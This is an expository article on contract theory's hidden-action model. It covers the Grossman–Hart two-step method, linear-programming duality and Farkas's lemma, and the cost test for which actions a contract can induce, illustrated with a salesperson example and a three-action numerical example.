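# Which hidden actions a contract can induce: the Grossman–Hart approach, linear programming and the cost test

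## The hidden-action problem and what it means to implement an action

Contract theory, a branch of microeconomics, studies how people can use agreements, especially payments, to give one another reasons to act. In one of its central models, the hidden-action model, a principal engages an agent to do something for her. The outcome depends partly on the action he chooses and partly on chance. She sees only the outcome, not the action, so she can base his pay only on the outcome. The principal enjoys the result while the agent bears the cost of producing it, a conflict economists call moral hazard.

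In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) finds this pattern between doctors and patients, lawyers and clients, managers and staff, and company boards and the chief executives they appoint. He traces the early models to a few economists writing between 1969 and 1975, including James Mirrlees. Holmström shared the prize with Oliver Hart, who, with Sanford Grossman, developed the method described below.

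A principal in this position needs to know which actions she can get the agent to take and what each would cost her. Some actions cannot be induced by any payment scheme, however generous.

### Actions, outcomes and contracts

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) uses the case of a salesperson whose employer can count his orders but cannot observe his effort. For simplicity, suppose that a month brings either one order or none. The salesperson can coast, which costs him nothing and produces an order with probability 0.2, or spend the month telephoning clients, which costs him the equivalent of 100 euros in time and effort and raises the probability to 0.7. An order earns the company 500 euros.

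In general the agent has $n$ actions, and action $i$ costs him $c_i \geq 0$. There are $m$ possible outcomes. Action $i$ leads to outcome $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$, and the list of these probabilities is the action's outcome distribution. Outcome $j$ brings the principal revenue $r_j$. A contract is a list of payments $t_1, \dots, t_m$, one for each outcome. If the agent takes action $i$, the principal's expected revenue and her expected payment to him are

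$$R_i = \sum_j p_{ij} r_j, \qquad T_i = \sum_j p_{ij} t_j .$$

The agent's expected payoff is $T_i - c_i$ and the principal's is $R_i - T_i$. Both expressions assume that the parties are risk neutral, so they care only about the average amount of money, not how much it varies. A model with a risk-averse agent replaces the payments with the agent's utility from them, which changes the cheapest contract a good deal.

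The model describes an action only by its cost and its outcome distribution. Holmström credits Mirrlees with seeing the advantage of treating the agent as choosing a distribution directly, instead of choosing an effort whose outcome also depends on random noise. Two actions with the same distribution therefore earn the agent the same expected pay under every contract, even if their costs differ.

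The model also assumes that the two parties know the same things when they sign. The principal knows the agent's costs and all the probabilities, so she can work out what he will do under any contract even though she will never see him do it. (An agent who privately knows his own cost before signing presents a further difficulty, which *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (2021) combines with this one.)

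### What a contract has to satisfy

Suppose the principal wants action $i$. The agent will take it only if no other action leaves him better off:

$$\sum_j p_{ij} t_j - c_i \;\geq\; \sum_j p_{kj} t_j - c_k \qquad \text{for every } k \neq i .$$

These are the incentive constraints, one for each alternative action, and a contract that satisfies them all is incentive compatible for action $i$. In the sales case there is only one alternative. Write $t_S$ for the payment after a sale and $t_N$ for the payment after none. Telephoning is a best choice when

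$$0.7\,t_S + 0.3\,t_N - 100 \;\geq\; 0.2\,t_S + 0.8\,t_N ,$$

which simplifies to $t_S - t_N \geq 200$. Only the gap between the payments matters. A flat salary has no gap, so a salesperson on a flat salary coasts, and a higher salary makes no difference.

He must also be willing to sign the contract. The participation constraint requires $T_i - c_i$ to be at least what he would get by refusing, which we can usually set to zero.

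Limited liability requires every payment to be non-negative, so money flows only from the principal to the agent. Without such a restriction, a risk-neutral agent poses little problem because, as Dütting and colleagues point out, the principal could sell him the project. In the sales case, the company would charge the salesperson just under 250 euros at the start of the month and let him keep the 500 euros from any order. Telephoning would then bring him an expected 350 euros for 100 euros' worth of effort, enough to cover the charge, and the company would keep nearly the whole surplus. But he would lose almost 250 euros in any month without an order, and salespeople do not normally make such payments to their employers.

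Limited liability can make the participation constraint redundant. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, assume that one of the agent's actions costs nothing. Since limited liability rules out negative payments, that action gives him an expected utility of at least zero. Any action he prefers to it must do at least as well, so he has no reason to refuse the contract.

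### Ties

If the salesperson is paid 200 euros for an order and nothing otherwise, his expected net gain is 40 euros whether he telephones or coasts. Under the standard convention, an indifferent agent takes whichever of his best actions the principal prefers, so here he telephones. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) includes this convention in its definition of a contract, which consists of the payments and a recommended action.

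Assuming that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour helps her only slightly. Suppose she adds to each payment a tiny fraction $\varepsilon$ of what she would otherwise have kept, $r_j - t_j$. The agent's expected utility from action $k$ then changes by $\varepsilon (R_k - T_k)$. Among the actions that were tied, he now strictly prefers the one that was best for her, and she can make the cost of this as small as she likes. Dütting and colleagues defend the convention with a small perturbation of this kind in their 2026 survey. The convention also has a technical purpose. If ties went against the principal, any bonus slightly above 200 euros would work but 200 would not, so there would be no cheapest contract.

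The convention assumes that the agent responds to a difference of even a fraction of a cent. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) studies agents who choose only approximately best actions. An arbitrarily small extra payment cannot be relied on to make such agents choose the intended action.

### Grossman and Hart's two steps

The principal has to decide both which action she wants and which payments to offer. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, separated the two decisions.

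1. Fix an action $i$ and find the contract that induces it at the lowest expected payment. Call that payment $C_i$. Do this for every action.
2. Choose the action for which $R_i - C_i$ is greatest, and offer the contract found for it.

Under limited liability, the cheapest way to get the salesperson to telephone is the 200-euro bonus, which costs the company an expected 140 euros. Expected revenue is 350 euros, which leaves an expected profit of 210 euros. If the salesperson coasts, the company pays nothing and makes an expected 100 euros, so it should pay for the telephoning.

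The principal loses nothing by proceeding this way, because any contract she might offer leads the agent to some action $i$ and pays him at least $C_i$ for it. Ties do not change this. Suppose the agent were indifferent, under the winning contract, between the chosen action and another that gave the principal more. The same contract could also induce the other action, so the principal would already have ranked that action higher in the second step.

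The principal's problem is easier if she first finds the least costly contract for each action and then chooses among the actions. Once the action is fixed, the probabilities and costs in the constraints are constants, and only the payments vary. Sekiguchi (2001), in *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models*, observes that the cost-minimisation problem for a single action is often a tractable convex program (roughly, one in which a contract that no small change can improve is optimal), while the problem of choosing action and payments together is not. The split also keeps revenue out of the first step, because the value of the outcomes to the principal affects which action she wants but not the cost of inducing a given action.

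Grossman and Hart's two-step method replaced a shortcut known as the first-order approach. When effort can take any value on a continuous scale, there are infinitely many incentive constraints. Most earlier analyses replaced them with the single condition that the slope of the agent's expected utility be zero at the intended effort. This condition checks only nearby efforts, so it can also hold at a minor peak, where the agent may do better by choosing a quite different effort. Hart and Holmstrom note in *The theory of contracts* that the first-order approach will sometimes select a payment scheme that violates the full set of incentive constraints, a problem that Mirrlees was the first to recognise. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, calls the approach logically invalid without additional assumptions. The two-step method does not need those assumptions, because its first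 step compares the intended action with every alternative.

### When the first step has no solution

The first step can fail. Suppose the salesperson has a third action, visiting clients in person, which costs him the equivalent of 150 euros in effort and produces an order with probability 0.7, the same as telephoning. The company may well prefer visits, perhaps because they build goodwill, but the contract cannot make his pay depend on goodwill. Whatever the company pays for orders, he expects to earn the same from visiting as from telephoning, and telephoning costs him 50 euros less, so no contract based on orders will make him visit.

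An action is implementable if some contract makes it a best choice for the agent, ties allowed. Sekiguchi requires that at least one contract satisfy all the constraints of the first-step problem, including participation. If the agent is risk-neutral and the principal is free to raise payments, the participation constraint does not affect which actions are implementable. Adding the same sum to every payment raises the agent's expected utility equally for all actions, so the incentive constraints still hold. A large enough sum will persuade him to sign and make every payment nonnegative. Requiring participation and nonnegative payments can therefore make an action more expensive, but whether it is implementable depends on the incentive constraints.

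The problem in the visits example is easy to spot because one alternative gives exactly the same outcome distribution as the intended action. An action can also be impossible to implement when no single alternative does this. A bonus large enough to make the agent give up a lazier action may lead him to choose a more strenuous one than intended, while a smaller bonus may leave him idle. The cost test gives the general rule: an action cannot be implemented if and only if some random mixture of the other actions gives the same outcome distribution at a lower expected cost.

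### Linear programs and their duals

For a risk-neutral agent, the first step is to solve a linear program, which means choosing numbers to minimise or maximise a weighted sum of them, subject to constraints that compare other weighted sums of the same numbers with fixed amounts. Firms have long used such programs for planning. Before he became an economist, Holmström worked for a Finnish conglomerate that used one with thousands of variables and hundreds of constraints to plan production and investment at all its factories. He came to distrust the project, partly because factory managers wanted to know which figures would win them the most resources. In the contract problem, we choose the payments $t_j$ to minimise the expected payment $T_i$, subject to the incentive constraints and $t_j \geq 0$.

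A feasible solution is any choice of numbers that satisfies all the constraints, even if it is not the best one. A program is feasible if it has at least one feasible solution, and infeasible otherwise. So an action is implementable when its program is feasible.

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, and the sales case shows where it comes from. The constraint for telephoning was $t_S - t_N \geq 200$. Multiply both sides by 0.7 to get

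$$0.7\,t_S - 0.7\,t_N \geq 140 .$$

The expected payment is $0.7\,t_S + 0.3\,t_N$. Since $t_N$ is not negative, this is at least as large as the left-hand side, and so at least 140. No contract that induces telephoning can therefore cost less than 140 euros. The 200-euro bonus costs exactly 140 euros, so it is the cheapest. The dual program finds the multipliers that give the highest lower bound of this kind. It has one multiplier for each incentive constraint and one inequality for each payment. Whenever the original program has an optimal solution, the highest lower bound equals the lowest cost.

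The same method shows that no contract can induce the visits. The payments cancel out of the constraint that compares visiting with telephoning, leaving $0 \geq 50$. Multiplying by any positive number $\lambda$ gives $0 \geq 50\lambda$, so the expected payment, which cannot be negative, would have to be at least $50\lambda$ for every $\lambda$. No finite payment is that large. Dütting and colleagues explain in their survey that, in general, the program for an action is infeasible precisely when its dual is unbounded. A solver that finds no contract can therefore supply multipliers that prove there is none.

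### A running example

Sekiguchi illustrates these ideas with an example that has three actions and two outcomes, one good and one bad. Actions that cost the agent more make the good outcome more likely.

| Action | Probability of the good outcome | Probability of the bad outcome | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | $\mu$, where $\mu > 1$ |

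In Sekiguchi's original the good outcome brings the principal revenue of 5 and the bad one nothing, and the agent's utility from a payment is its square root. It is simpler to begin with a risk-neutral agent and to leave the revenue unspecified, since revenue has no bearing on which actions are implementable. Write $t_G$ and $t_B$ for the payments after the good and the bad outcome. To induce action 2, a contract has to satisfy

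$$0.5\,t_G + 0.5\,t_B - 1 \;\geq\; 0.1\,t_G + 0.9\,t_B ,$$

$$0.5\,t_G + 0.5\,t_B - 1 \;\geq\; 0.9\,t_G + 0.1\,t_B - \mu .$$

Whether any pair of payments satisfies both inequalities depends on $\mu$, the cost of an action the principal is not trying to induce.

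## Testing whether an action can be implemented

As in the sales case, only the gap between the payments matters. This gap, $b = t_G - t_B$, is the agent's bonus for a good outcome. The first inequality becomes $0.4\,b \geq 1$, so the bonus must be at least 2.5, or the agent will prefer action 1. The second becomes $0.4\,b \leq \mu - 1$, so the bonus must be at most $2.5(\mu - 1)$, or he will prefer action 3.

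If $\mu = 1.5$, the bonus would have to be at least 2.5 and at most 1.25, so no contract induces action 2. If $\mu = 3$, any bonus from 2.5 to 5 induces it. The two limits are equal at $\mu = 2$, so a contract can induce action 2 exactly when action 3 costs the agent at least 2.

Moving from action 1 to action 2 raises the probability of the good outcome by 0.4 and costs the agent 1. Moving from action 2 to action 3 raises it by another 0.4 and, at $\mu = 1.5$, costs him another 0.5. Any bonus that makes the first move worthwhile makes the second even more worthwhile, so the agent never chooses action 2.

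Comparing only the costs of the actions, without payments, gives the same threshold. An agent who tosses a fair coin between actions 1 and 3 gets the good outcome with probability $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.5$, just as he would with action 2. The coin toss costs him $\mu/2$ on average, while action 2 costs him 1. The coin toss therefore costs less at $\mu = 1.5$ (0.75), the same at $\mu = 2$, and more at $\mu = 3$ (1.5).

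### The cost test

In general, action $i$ is implementable if and only if there are no weights $\gamma_k \geq 0$ on the other actions such that

$$\sum_{k \neq i} \gamma_k\, p_{kj} = p_{ij} \ \text{ for every outcome } j, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k \neq i} \gamma_k\, c_k < c_i .$$

The statement does not require the weights to sum to one, but Sekiguchi points out that they must. Summing the equalities over all outcomes gives $\sum_k \gamma_k = 1$, because each action's probabilities sum to one. The weights are therefore the probabilities of a random choice among the other actions.

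It is easy to show that such a mixture rules out every contract. Take any payments $t_j$, multiply the equality for outcome $j$ by $t_j$, and add. The result is $\sum_k \gamma_k T_k = T_i$, so the mixture earns the agent the same expected pay as action $i$. Since it costs him less,

$$\sum_{k \neq i} \gamma_k\,(T_k - c_k) \;>\; T_i - c_i .$$

The left-hand side is an average of the agent's payoffs from the other actions. An average can exceed a number only if at least one of the averaged payoffs does, so under any contract the agent prefers at least one other action to action $i$.

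Under any given contract, the agent takes the action that is best for him, and that action can change with the contract. In the running example at $\mu = 1.5$, he prefers action 1 if the bonus is below 1.875 and action 3 if it is above. The mixture combines these two cases into a single argument that covers every contract, and the agent does not need to be able to randomize.

Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Contracts*, give an example with three outcomes and four actions. The first action costs the agent nothing and always leads to the first outcome. The second and third actions each cost 1 and always lead to the second and third outcomes, respectively. The fourth costs 3 and leads to the second or third outcome with equal probability. No contract can induce the fourth action, because tossing a coin between the second and third actions gives the same distribution of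 outcomes at a cost of 1. If a contract pays more for the second outcome than for the third, the agent does better by taking the second action, which always earns the higher payment and costs 2 less. If it pays more for the third outcome, he does better with the third action, and if it pays the same for both, either action is better for him than the fourth.

### Why only a cheaper mixture can block an action

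Conversely, if no equivalent mixture has a lower cost, some contract induces the action. Sekiguchi finds this half of the cost test the surprising one, since we might expect a large set of incentive constraints to conflict.

With two outcomes, a diagram makes the result plausible. Each action is a point, with the probability $p$ of the good outcome on the horizontal axis and the cost on the vertical axis. Mixtures of two actions lie on the straight line between their points. Expected pay is $t_B + b\,p$, so a contract is also a straight line, with slope $b$. The agent's payoff from an action is the vertical distance from its point up to the contract line. If a ruler with slope $b$ starts below all the points and slides upwards, the first point it touches is the action he chooses. A ruler of some slope can touch action 2 first, or at the same time as another action, only if action 2's point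 is not above the line joining actions 1 and 3. At $p = 0.5$ that line has height $\mu/2$, which again gives $\mu \geq 2$.

For any number of outcomes, the proof relies on Farkas's lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities. Take a finite list of inequalities, each of which requires a weighted sum of the unknowns to be at least some number. According to the lemma, exactly one of two things is true:

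- Some values of the unknowns satisfy all the inequalities.
- We can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them so that the unknowns cancel and the result is "zero is at least $d$", where $d$ is a positive number.

These cannot both be true, because values that satisfied every inequality would also satisfy any such sum. But one of them must be true, so if the inequalities have no solution, some weighted sum of them is a contradiction.

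We can prove this by eliminating the unknown payments one at a time, starting with any one of them, say $t_1$. Some of the inequalities set a lower limit on $t_1$ in terms of the other payments, some set an upper limit, and the rest do not involve it. A suitable $t_1$ exists exactly when every lower limit is at or below every upper limit, so we can replace the inequalities that involve $t_1$ with these comparisons between limits. Each comparison is the sum of two of the old inequalities, each multiplied by a positive number so that $t_1$ cancels.

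We then do the same for $t_2$ and continue until only comparisons between numbers remain. If they are all true, we can work backwards and choose the payments one by one. If one is false, it is a contradiction of the kind the lemma describes, and we can trace it back to multipliers on the original inequalities. The calculation at the start of this section was the last step of such an elimination. It required the lower limit on the bonus, 2.5, to be no greater than the upper limit, $2.5(\mu - 1)$.

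To apply the lemma to contracts, write the incentive constraint for each alternative action $k$ with the payments on the left:

$$\sum_j (p_{ij} - p_{kj})\, t_j \;\geq\; c_i - c_k .$$

If no payments satisfy all these constraints, Farkas's lemma supplies multipliers $\lambda_k \geq 0$ with

$$\sum_{k \neq i} \lambda_k\,(p_{ij} - p_{kj}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_{k \neq i} \lambda_k\,(c_i - c_k) > 0 .$$

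These multipliers need not sum to one, since doubling them all would leave both conditions true. But they cannot all be zero, because the second sum is positive. Their total $\Lambda$ is therefore positive, and the weights $\gamma_k = \lambda_k / \Lambda$ sum to one. Dividing both conditions by $\Lambda$ gives $\sum_k \gamma_k p_{kj} = p_{ij}$ and $\sum_k \gamma_k c_k < c_i$, so the mixture with these weights has the same outcome distribution as action $i$ and a lower cost. Such a mixture exists whenever no contract implements action $i$, which completes the proof.

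### Running the test

A linear-programming solver can carry out the test.

1. Take the incentive constraints for action $i$, together with non-negative payments.
2. Ask the solver to minimise zero subject to these constraints. With nothing to minimise, any contract that satisfies them counts as a solution. If the solver returns payments, the action is implementable.
3. If the solver reports that the constraints are infeasible, ask for the dual multipliers that prove it. Divide each by their total to get the cheaper mixture.

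Dütting and colleagues use the same zero objective in their proof of the test in *Ambiguous Contracts*. The dual then maximises $\sum_k \lambda_k (c_i - c_k)$ over non-negative multipliers that satisfy $\sum_k \lambda_k (p_{ij} - p_{kj}) \leq 0$ for every outcome $j$. Setting every multiplier to zero is allowed and gives a value of zero. Any choice with a positive value can be scaled up without limit, as in the visits example, so the dual is unbounded when no contract implements action $i$ and has a value of zero otherwise.

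The dual has inequalities where the previous proof had equalities, because the payments must now be non-negative. After we divide the multipliers by their total, the constraints only require the mixture to give each outcome at least as much probability as action $i$ does. But both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the mixture can't give any outcome strictly more, and the two distributions must be the same. This fits the earlier finding that limited liability does not affect which actions are implementable.

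In the running example at $\mu = 1.5$, the constraints for action 2 are $0.4\,b \geq 1$ and $-0.4\,b \geq -0.5$. Adding them with a multiplier of 1 on each gives the false inequality $0 \geq 0.5$. Dividing the multipliers by their total of 2 gives the fair coin toss between actions 1 and 3. Dividing 0.5 by the same total gives 0.25, the amount the coin toss saves the agent compared with action 2.

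Either result of the test is easy to check without the solver. A reader can confirm that a contract implements the action by calculating the agent's payoff from each action, or that no contract does by calculating the distribution and cost of the mixture.

We can also search directly for the lowest-cost mixture of the other actions that reproduces action $i$'s distribution. Action $i$ fails the test if this mixture costs less than $c_i$, and passes otherwise, including when no such mixture exists. This is also a linear program, with one equation for each of the $m$ outcomes. When a linear program of this form has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive weights than equations, so we need to consider only mixtures of at most $m$ actions. With two outcomes, this means checking only single actions and pairs, however many actions the agent has.

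### Shortcuts

An action passes the cost test, whatever its cost, if no mixture of the other actions reproduces its outcome distribution, because then no equivalent mixture could have a lower cost. Sekiguchi takes this shortcut from *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (1991), where Hermalin and Katz call it the convex-hull condition. The convex hull of a set of distributions is the set of all their mixtures, so the condition requires the intended action's distribution to lie outside the convex hull of the other actions' distributions.

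In that case we can give each outcome a score such that the intended action has a strictly higher expected score than any other. Geometrically, a flat surface separates the intended distribution from the convex hull of the rest. If the principal pays the agent in proportion to the score, she can set the rate high enough that the differences in expected pay outweigh any differences in cost.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the running example, the distribution of action 2 is always a mixture of the distributions of the other two actions, yet action 2 is implementable when $\mu = 3$. With only two outcomes, any action whose probability of the good outcome lies between those of two other actions violates the condition, and we can only determine whether it is implementable by comparing costs.

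An implementable action is easiest to recognise when it makes some outcome more likely than any other action does. No mixture of the other actions can match that probability, because the mixture's probability is an average of smaller numbers. The same argument works if the action makes an outcome less likely than any other action does. The principal can offer a large bonus for the outcome in the first case and pay much less when it occurs in the second. Actions 1 and 3 in the running example are therefore implementable for every value of $\mu$.

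In an example from the 2026 survey by Dütting and colleagues, this shortcut settles the question for all three actions. The first action always produces the first outcome. The second action produces the second and third outcomes with probability 1/2 each, and the third action produces them with probabilities 1/6 and 5/6. The first outcome is therefore most likely under the first action, the second under the second, and the third under the third, so all three actions can be implemented.

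Economists often assume the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that higher outcomes are stronger evidence of greater effort. As Sekiguchi notes, the greatest effort then makes the best outcome more likely than any other effort does, so it is implementable. But the property does not guarantee that intermediate efforts are implementable. The running example satisfies the property for every value of $\mu$, yet action 2 fails the test when $\mu$ is below 2.

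The shortcut also works for groups of outcomes. Edlin and Hermalin (2001), in *Implementing the First Best in an Agency Relationship with Renegotiation*, build a contract around a set of signals that the intended action makes more likely than any other action does. Suppose the intended action leads to four outcomes with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. One alternative gives 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, and the other gives 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. No single outcome is more likely under the intended action than under both alternatives, or less likely than under both. But the intended action produces one of the first two outcomes with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for each alternative. A large enough bonus for either of those outcomes will therefore induce the intended action.

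### Making the action the agent's only best choice

An action that passes the cost test may still tie with others as the agent's best choice. The principal can make it the agent's unique best choice only if every equivalent mixture costs strictly more than the action itself.

This follows from the ordinary test. Suppose the principal wants the agent to prefer action $i$ to every alternative by at least some margin $\delta > 0$. Each incentive constraint becomes

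$$T_i - c_i \;\geq\; T_k - c_k + \delta .$$

Moving $\delta$ to the left-hand side gives the ordinary constraint for an action that costs $c_i + \delta$. So the principal can achieve the margin exactly when action $i$ would still pass the cost test if it cost $\delta$ more. The largest possible margin is the cost of the lowest-cost equivalent mixture minus $c_i$. If no equivalent mixture exists, she can make the margin as large as she likes.

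At $\mu = 3$ in the running example, the coin toss costs 1.5 and action 2 costs 1, so the agent can prefer action 2 by a margin of at most 0.5. A bonus of 3.75, halfway between the two limits, achieves this margin. If the principal pays nothing after the bad outcome, the agent gets 0.875 from action 2 and 0.375 from each of the others. At $\mu = 2$ the only bonus that works is 2.5, which gives him 0.25 from each of the three actions. He would choose action 3 if the bonus were slightly higher and action 1 if it were slightly lower.

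Therefore, at $\mu = 2$, the small change in payments that usually breaks ties cannot make action 2 the agent's unique best choice. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues say that the cost test characterises implementable actions only "up to tie-breaking".

The exception usually does not reduce the principal's payoff. Suppose a contract induces action $i$, and an equivalent mixture has the same cost. The agent's average payoff over the actions in the mixture equals his payoff from action $i$. None of them can give him more, so each must give him the same. The mixture also leads to the same revenue and the same pay as action $i$, so the principal's average payoff over those actions equals her payoff from action $i$. At least one of them is therefore at least as good for her as action $i$, so she does not need the agent to choose action $i$ itself.

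This argument assumes that the principal cares about the agent's action only through the outcome. Suppose visiting clients cost the salesperson 100 euros, the same as telephoning them. Visits would then be implementable, but only if ties are allowed. A company that wanted visits for goodwill would have to rely on him to choose them when he had no reason to prefer them to calls.

### Who discovered the test

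Economists and computer scientists give different accounts of where the cost test comes from. *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* attributes it to Grossman and Hart's 1983 paper. Sekiguchi attributes it to Hermalin and Katz, and credits Grossman and Hart only with the two-step method. *Ambiguous Contracts* cites Hermalin and Katz's second proposition. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues credit nobody and describe the test as an immediate consequence of linear programming duality.

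Paul Dütting and Inbal Talgam-Cohen co-wrote the 2021 paper that credited Grossman and Hart with the test. In their 2026 survey with Michal Feldman, they instead credit Hermalin and Katz with the test, and Grossman and Hart with the idea behind solving one program for each action.

The later attribution is better supported. In their abstract, Grossman and Hart say that the best way to implement an action can be found by solving a convex program, provided that the agent's preferences over income lotteries do not depend on his action. They mention no condition on mixtures, but this is only weak evidence because abstracts leave out a great deal. However, Hermalin and Katz, whose paper is about renegotiation, list the set of actions a principal can induce among its main subjects.

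Ten years later, Edlin and Hermalin published a correction to the 1991 paper, whose proof of its fourth proposition was wrong. The error does not affect the cost test. In one of their examples, the agent can take action 0 or action 1, and action 1 raises the probability of one of two signals from 1/2 to 3/4. Edlin and Hermalin still cite the second proposition to show that action 1 is implementable.

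Sekiguchi describes Hermalin and Katz's condition as a direct application of a theorem that Fan published in 1956 on when a system of linear inequalities has a solution. Fan's theorem serves the same purpose here as Farkas's lemma. In *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet trace the history of what they call the "linear approach" to incentives. They had used it in 1979 for collective decisions among people with private information, and Crémer and McLean used it in 1985 to design selling rules for a monopolist. In 1989, Legros and Matsushima separately applied it to hidden actions in teams.

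Legros and Matsushima (1991) apply the same technique to partners who share what they produce. They reach a different condition because there is no principal to cover the payments, so whatever one partner gains in transfers, the others must lose. Suppose every partner had a deviation, perhaps a random one, that changed the outcome probabilities by the same amount. The partners could not then tell from the outcome who had deviated, so they could not punish one without rewarding another. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet show that transfers can enforce a plan with a non-negative total surplus exactly when no such set of deviations has a positive total gain. With a principal who can pay or keep any amount, only deviations that leave the outcome probabilities unchanged can prevent enforcement, and the condition reduces to the cost test.

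Riordan and Sappington (1988) study a regulated monopolist that privately knows its costs. After the firm has produced, the regulator sees a signal related to those costs and can make payments depend on it. Sekiguchi shows that the firm's choice of which costs to report is then mathematically similar to an agent's choice of a hidden action. Riordan and Sappington gave a sufficient condition for the regulator to achieve the ideal outcome, but not a general test of which actions a contract can induce.

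### Sekiguchi's restatement

With many possible outcomes, it can be hard to see which distributions are mixtures of which. Sekiguchi therefore restates the test as a maximisation problem. Let $m$ stand for any random choice among the agent's actions, including the certain choice of action $i$, and let $c(m)$ be its expected cost. Action $i$ is implementable if and only if there are two functions, $g$ and $h$, such that:

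- $g$ has the same value for action $i$ as for every mixture with the same outcome distribution.
- $h$ is strictly increasing.
- Action $i$ maximises $g(m) - h(c(m))$ over all mixtures $m$.

To prove this, first suppose a contract induces action $i$. Let $g(m)$ be the agent's expected pay under that contract and let $h(c) = c$. The third condition is then the requirement that action $i$ be a best choice for him. Conversely, suppose such functions exist but there is also an equivalent mixture with a lower cost. That mixture would have the same value of $g$ as action $i$ and a lower value of $h$, so action $i$ would not be the maximum, a contradiction.

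The restatement is most useful for the first-best action, the one the principal would choose if she could observe and enforce it. This action is particularly interesting when the parties can renegotiate. When revenue depends only on the outcome, two actions or mixtures with the same outcome distribution yield the same expected revenue, so revenue is a natural choice for $g$.

If the agent is risk neutral, take $h(c) = c$. The theorem then implies that any action that maximises expected revenue minus cost is implementable. Giving the agent all the revenue implements such an action, as in the sale of the project to the salesperson. In Sekiguchi's example, where the good outcome is worth 5, this means a bonus of 5. Action 2 yields 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 after costs and action 3 yields $4.5 - \mu$, so action 2 is first-best when $\mu$ is at least 3. This condition is sufficient for implementability but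 not necessary, since we know that action 2 is implementable from $\mu = 2$.

The cost test also applies to a risk-averse agent, with his utility from each payment in place of the payment. The first-best action can then fail the test. With the square-root utility of Sekiguchi's original example, the principal must make a guaranteed payment of $c^2$ to compensate him for a cost of $c$. Action 2 earns her 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 and action 3 earns her $4.5 - \mu^2$, so action 2 is first-best once $\mu$ reaches about 1.73, but it is not implementable until $\mu$ reaches 2.

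Sekiguchi explains this gap by asking what the principal would do if she could also order the agent to randomise. At $\mu = 1.8$, a coin toss between actions 1 and 3 would give her expected revenue of 2.5 and cost the agent 0.9 on average. A fixed payment of 0.81 would compensate him and leave her 1.69, which is more than she gets from action 2. A first-best action that no mixture can beat in this way is always implementable, because it satisfies the theorem with $g$ as revenue and $h(c)$ as the payment that compensates the agent for cost $c$, which is $c^2$ here. In the example, action 2 meets this condition exactly when $\mu$ is at least 2, which is also when it passes the cost test.

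When the agent's utility function is smooth and strictly concave, the principal can check this condition from the expected revenue and cost of each action, without knowing the probability of every outcome. For other actions the restatement is less helpful, because she has to find suitable functions $g$ and $h$ herself. The proof always supplies a pair, but it takes $g$ from a contract that already induces the action.

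## Finding the cheapest contract for a risk-neutral agent

Several contracts may induce an action that passes the cost test. At $\mu = 3$ in the running example, any bonus from 2.5 to 5 induces action 2, and adding the same sum to both payments doesn't change this. The principal wants the contract with the lowest expected payment. Under limited liability, even that contract often pays the agent more than the action costs him.

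### The minimum-payment program

To find the cheapest contract for action $i$, the principal solves

$$\min_{t} \ \sum_j p_{ij}\, t_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j (p_{ij} - p_{kj})\, t_j \geq c_i - c_k \ \text{ for every } k \neq i, \qquad t_j \geq 0 \ \text{ for every } j .$$

The constraints are the same as in the solver's version of the cost test, but the objective is the expected payment instead of zero. If none of the agent's actions has zero cost, the principal must also add the participation constraint $T_i \geq c_i$.

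The dual is

$$\max_{\lambda} \ \sum_{k \neq i} \lambda_k\,(c_i - c_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k \neq i} \lambda_k\,(p_{ij} - p_{kj}) \leq p_{ij} \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad \lambda_k \geq 0 .$$

As in the sales case, any multipliers that satisfy these constraints give a lower bound on the expected payment, because the coefficient of each payment $t_j$ in the weighted sum of the incentive constraints is then at most $p_{ij}$.

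In the running example at $\mu = 3$, the cheapest contract for action 2 pays 2.5 after the good outcome and nothing after the bad one, for an expected payment of 1.25. A multiplier of 1.25 on the constraint for action 1, and zero on the other, confirms that nothing cheaper works. It turns $0.4\,b \geq 1$ into

$$0.5\,t_G - 0.5\,t_B \geq 1.25 ,$$

and the expected payment, $0.5\,t_G + 0.5\,t_B$, is at least as large as the left-hand side.

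To induce action 3, a contract must make the agent prefer it to action 1, which requires a bonus of at least 3.75, and to action 2, which requires at least 5. The cheapest contract therefore pays 5 after the good outcome and nothing after the bad one, for an expected payment of 4.5. A multiplier of 2.25 on the constraint for action 2 gives the same figure.

### What the multipliers measure

Each multiplier is the rate at which the lowest expected payment rises when an alternative action becomes slightly less costly for the agent. If action 2 cost him 0.9 instead of 1, the bonus for action 3 would have to rise from 5 to 5.25, and the expected payment would rise from 4.5 to 4.725. This increase of 0.225 equals the multiplier, 2.25, times the reduction in cost, 0.1.

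Action 1 has a multiplier of zero in the program for action 3 because the agent strictly prefers action 3. With a bonus of 5, he expects 1.5 from action 3 after his costs and only 0.5 from action 1, so a small change in the cost of action 1 would not change the cheapest contract. By complementary slackness, a general property of linear programs, an alternative can have a positive multiplier only if the agent is indifferent between it and the intended action. The property also has a second part, which concerns the payments and can be used to find which outcomes the principal should pay for.

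### Partial imitation

We can also read the dual as a search over mixtures. Let $\Lambda$ be the sum of the multipliers, and divide each multiplier by it to get weights $\gamma_k$ that sum to one. The dual constraint for outcome $j$ becomes

$$\sum_{k \neq i} \gamma_k\, p_{kj} \;\geq\; \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\Lambda}\Big)\, p_{ij} .$$

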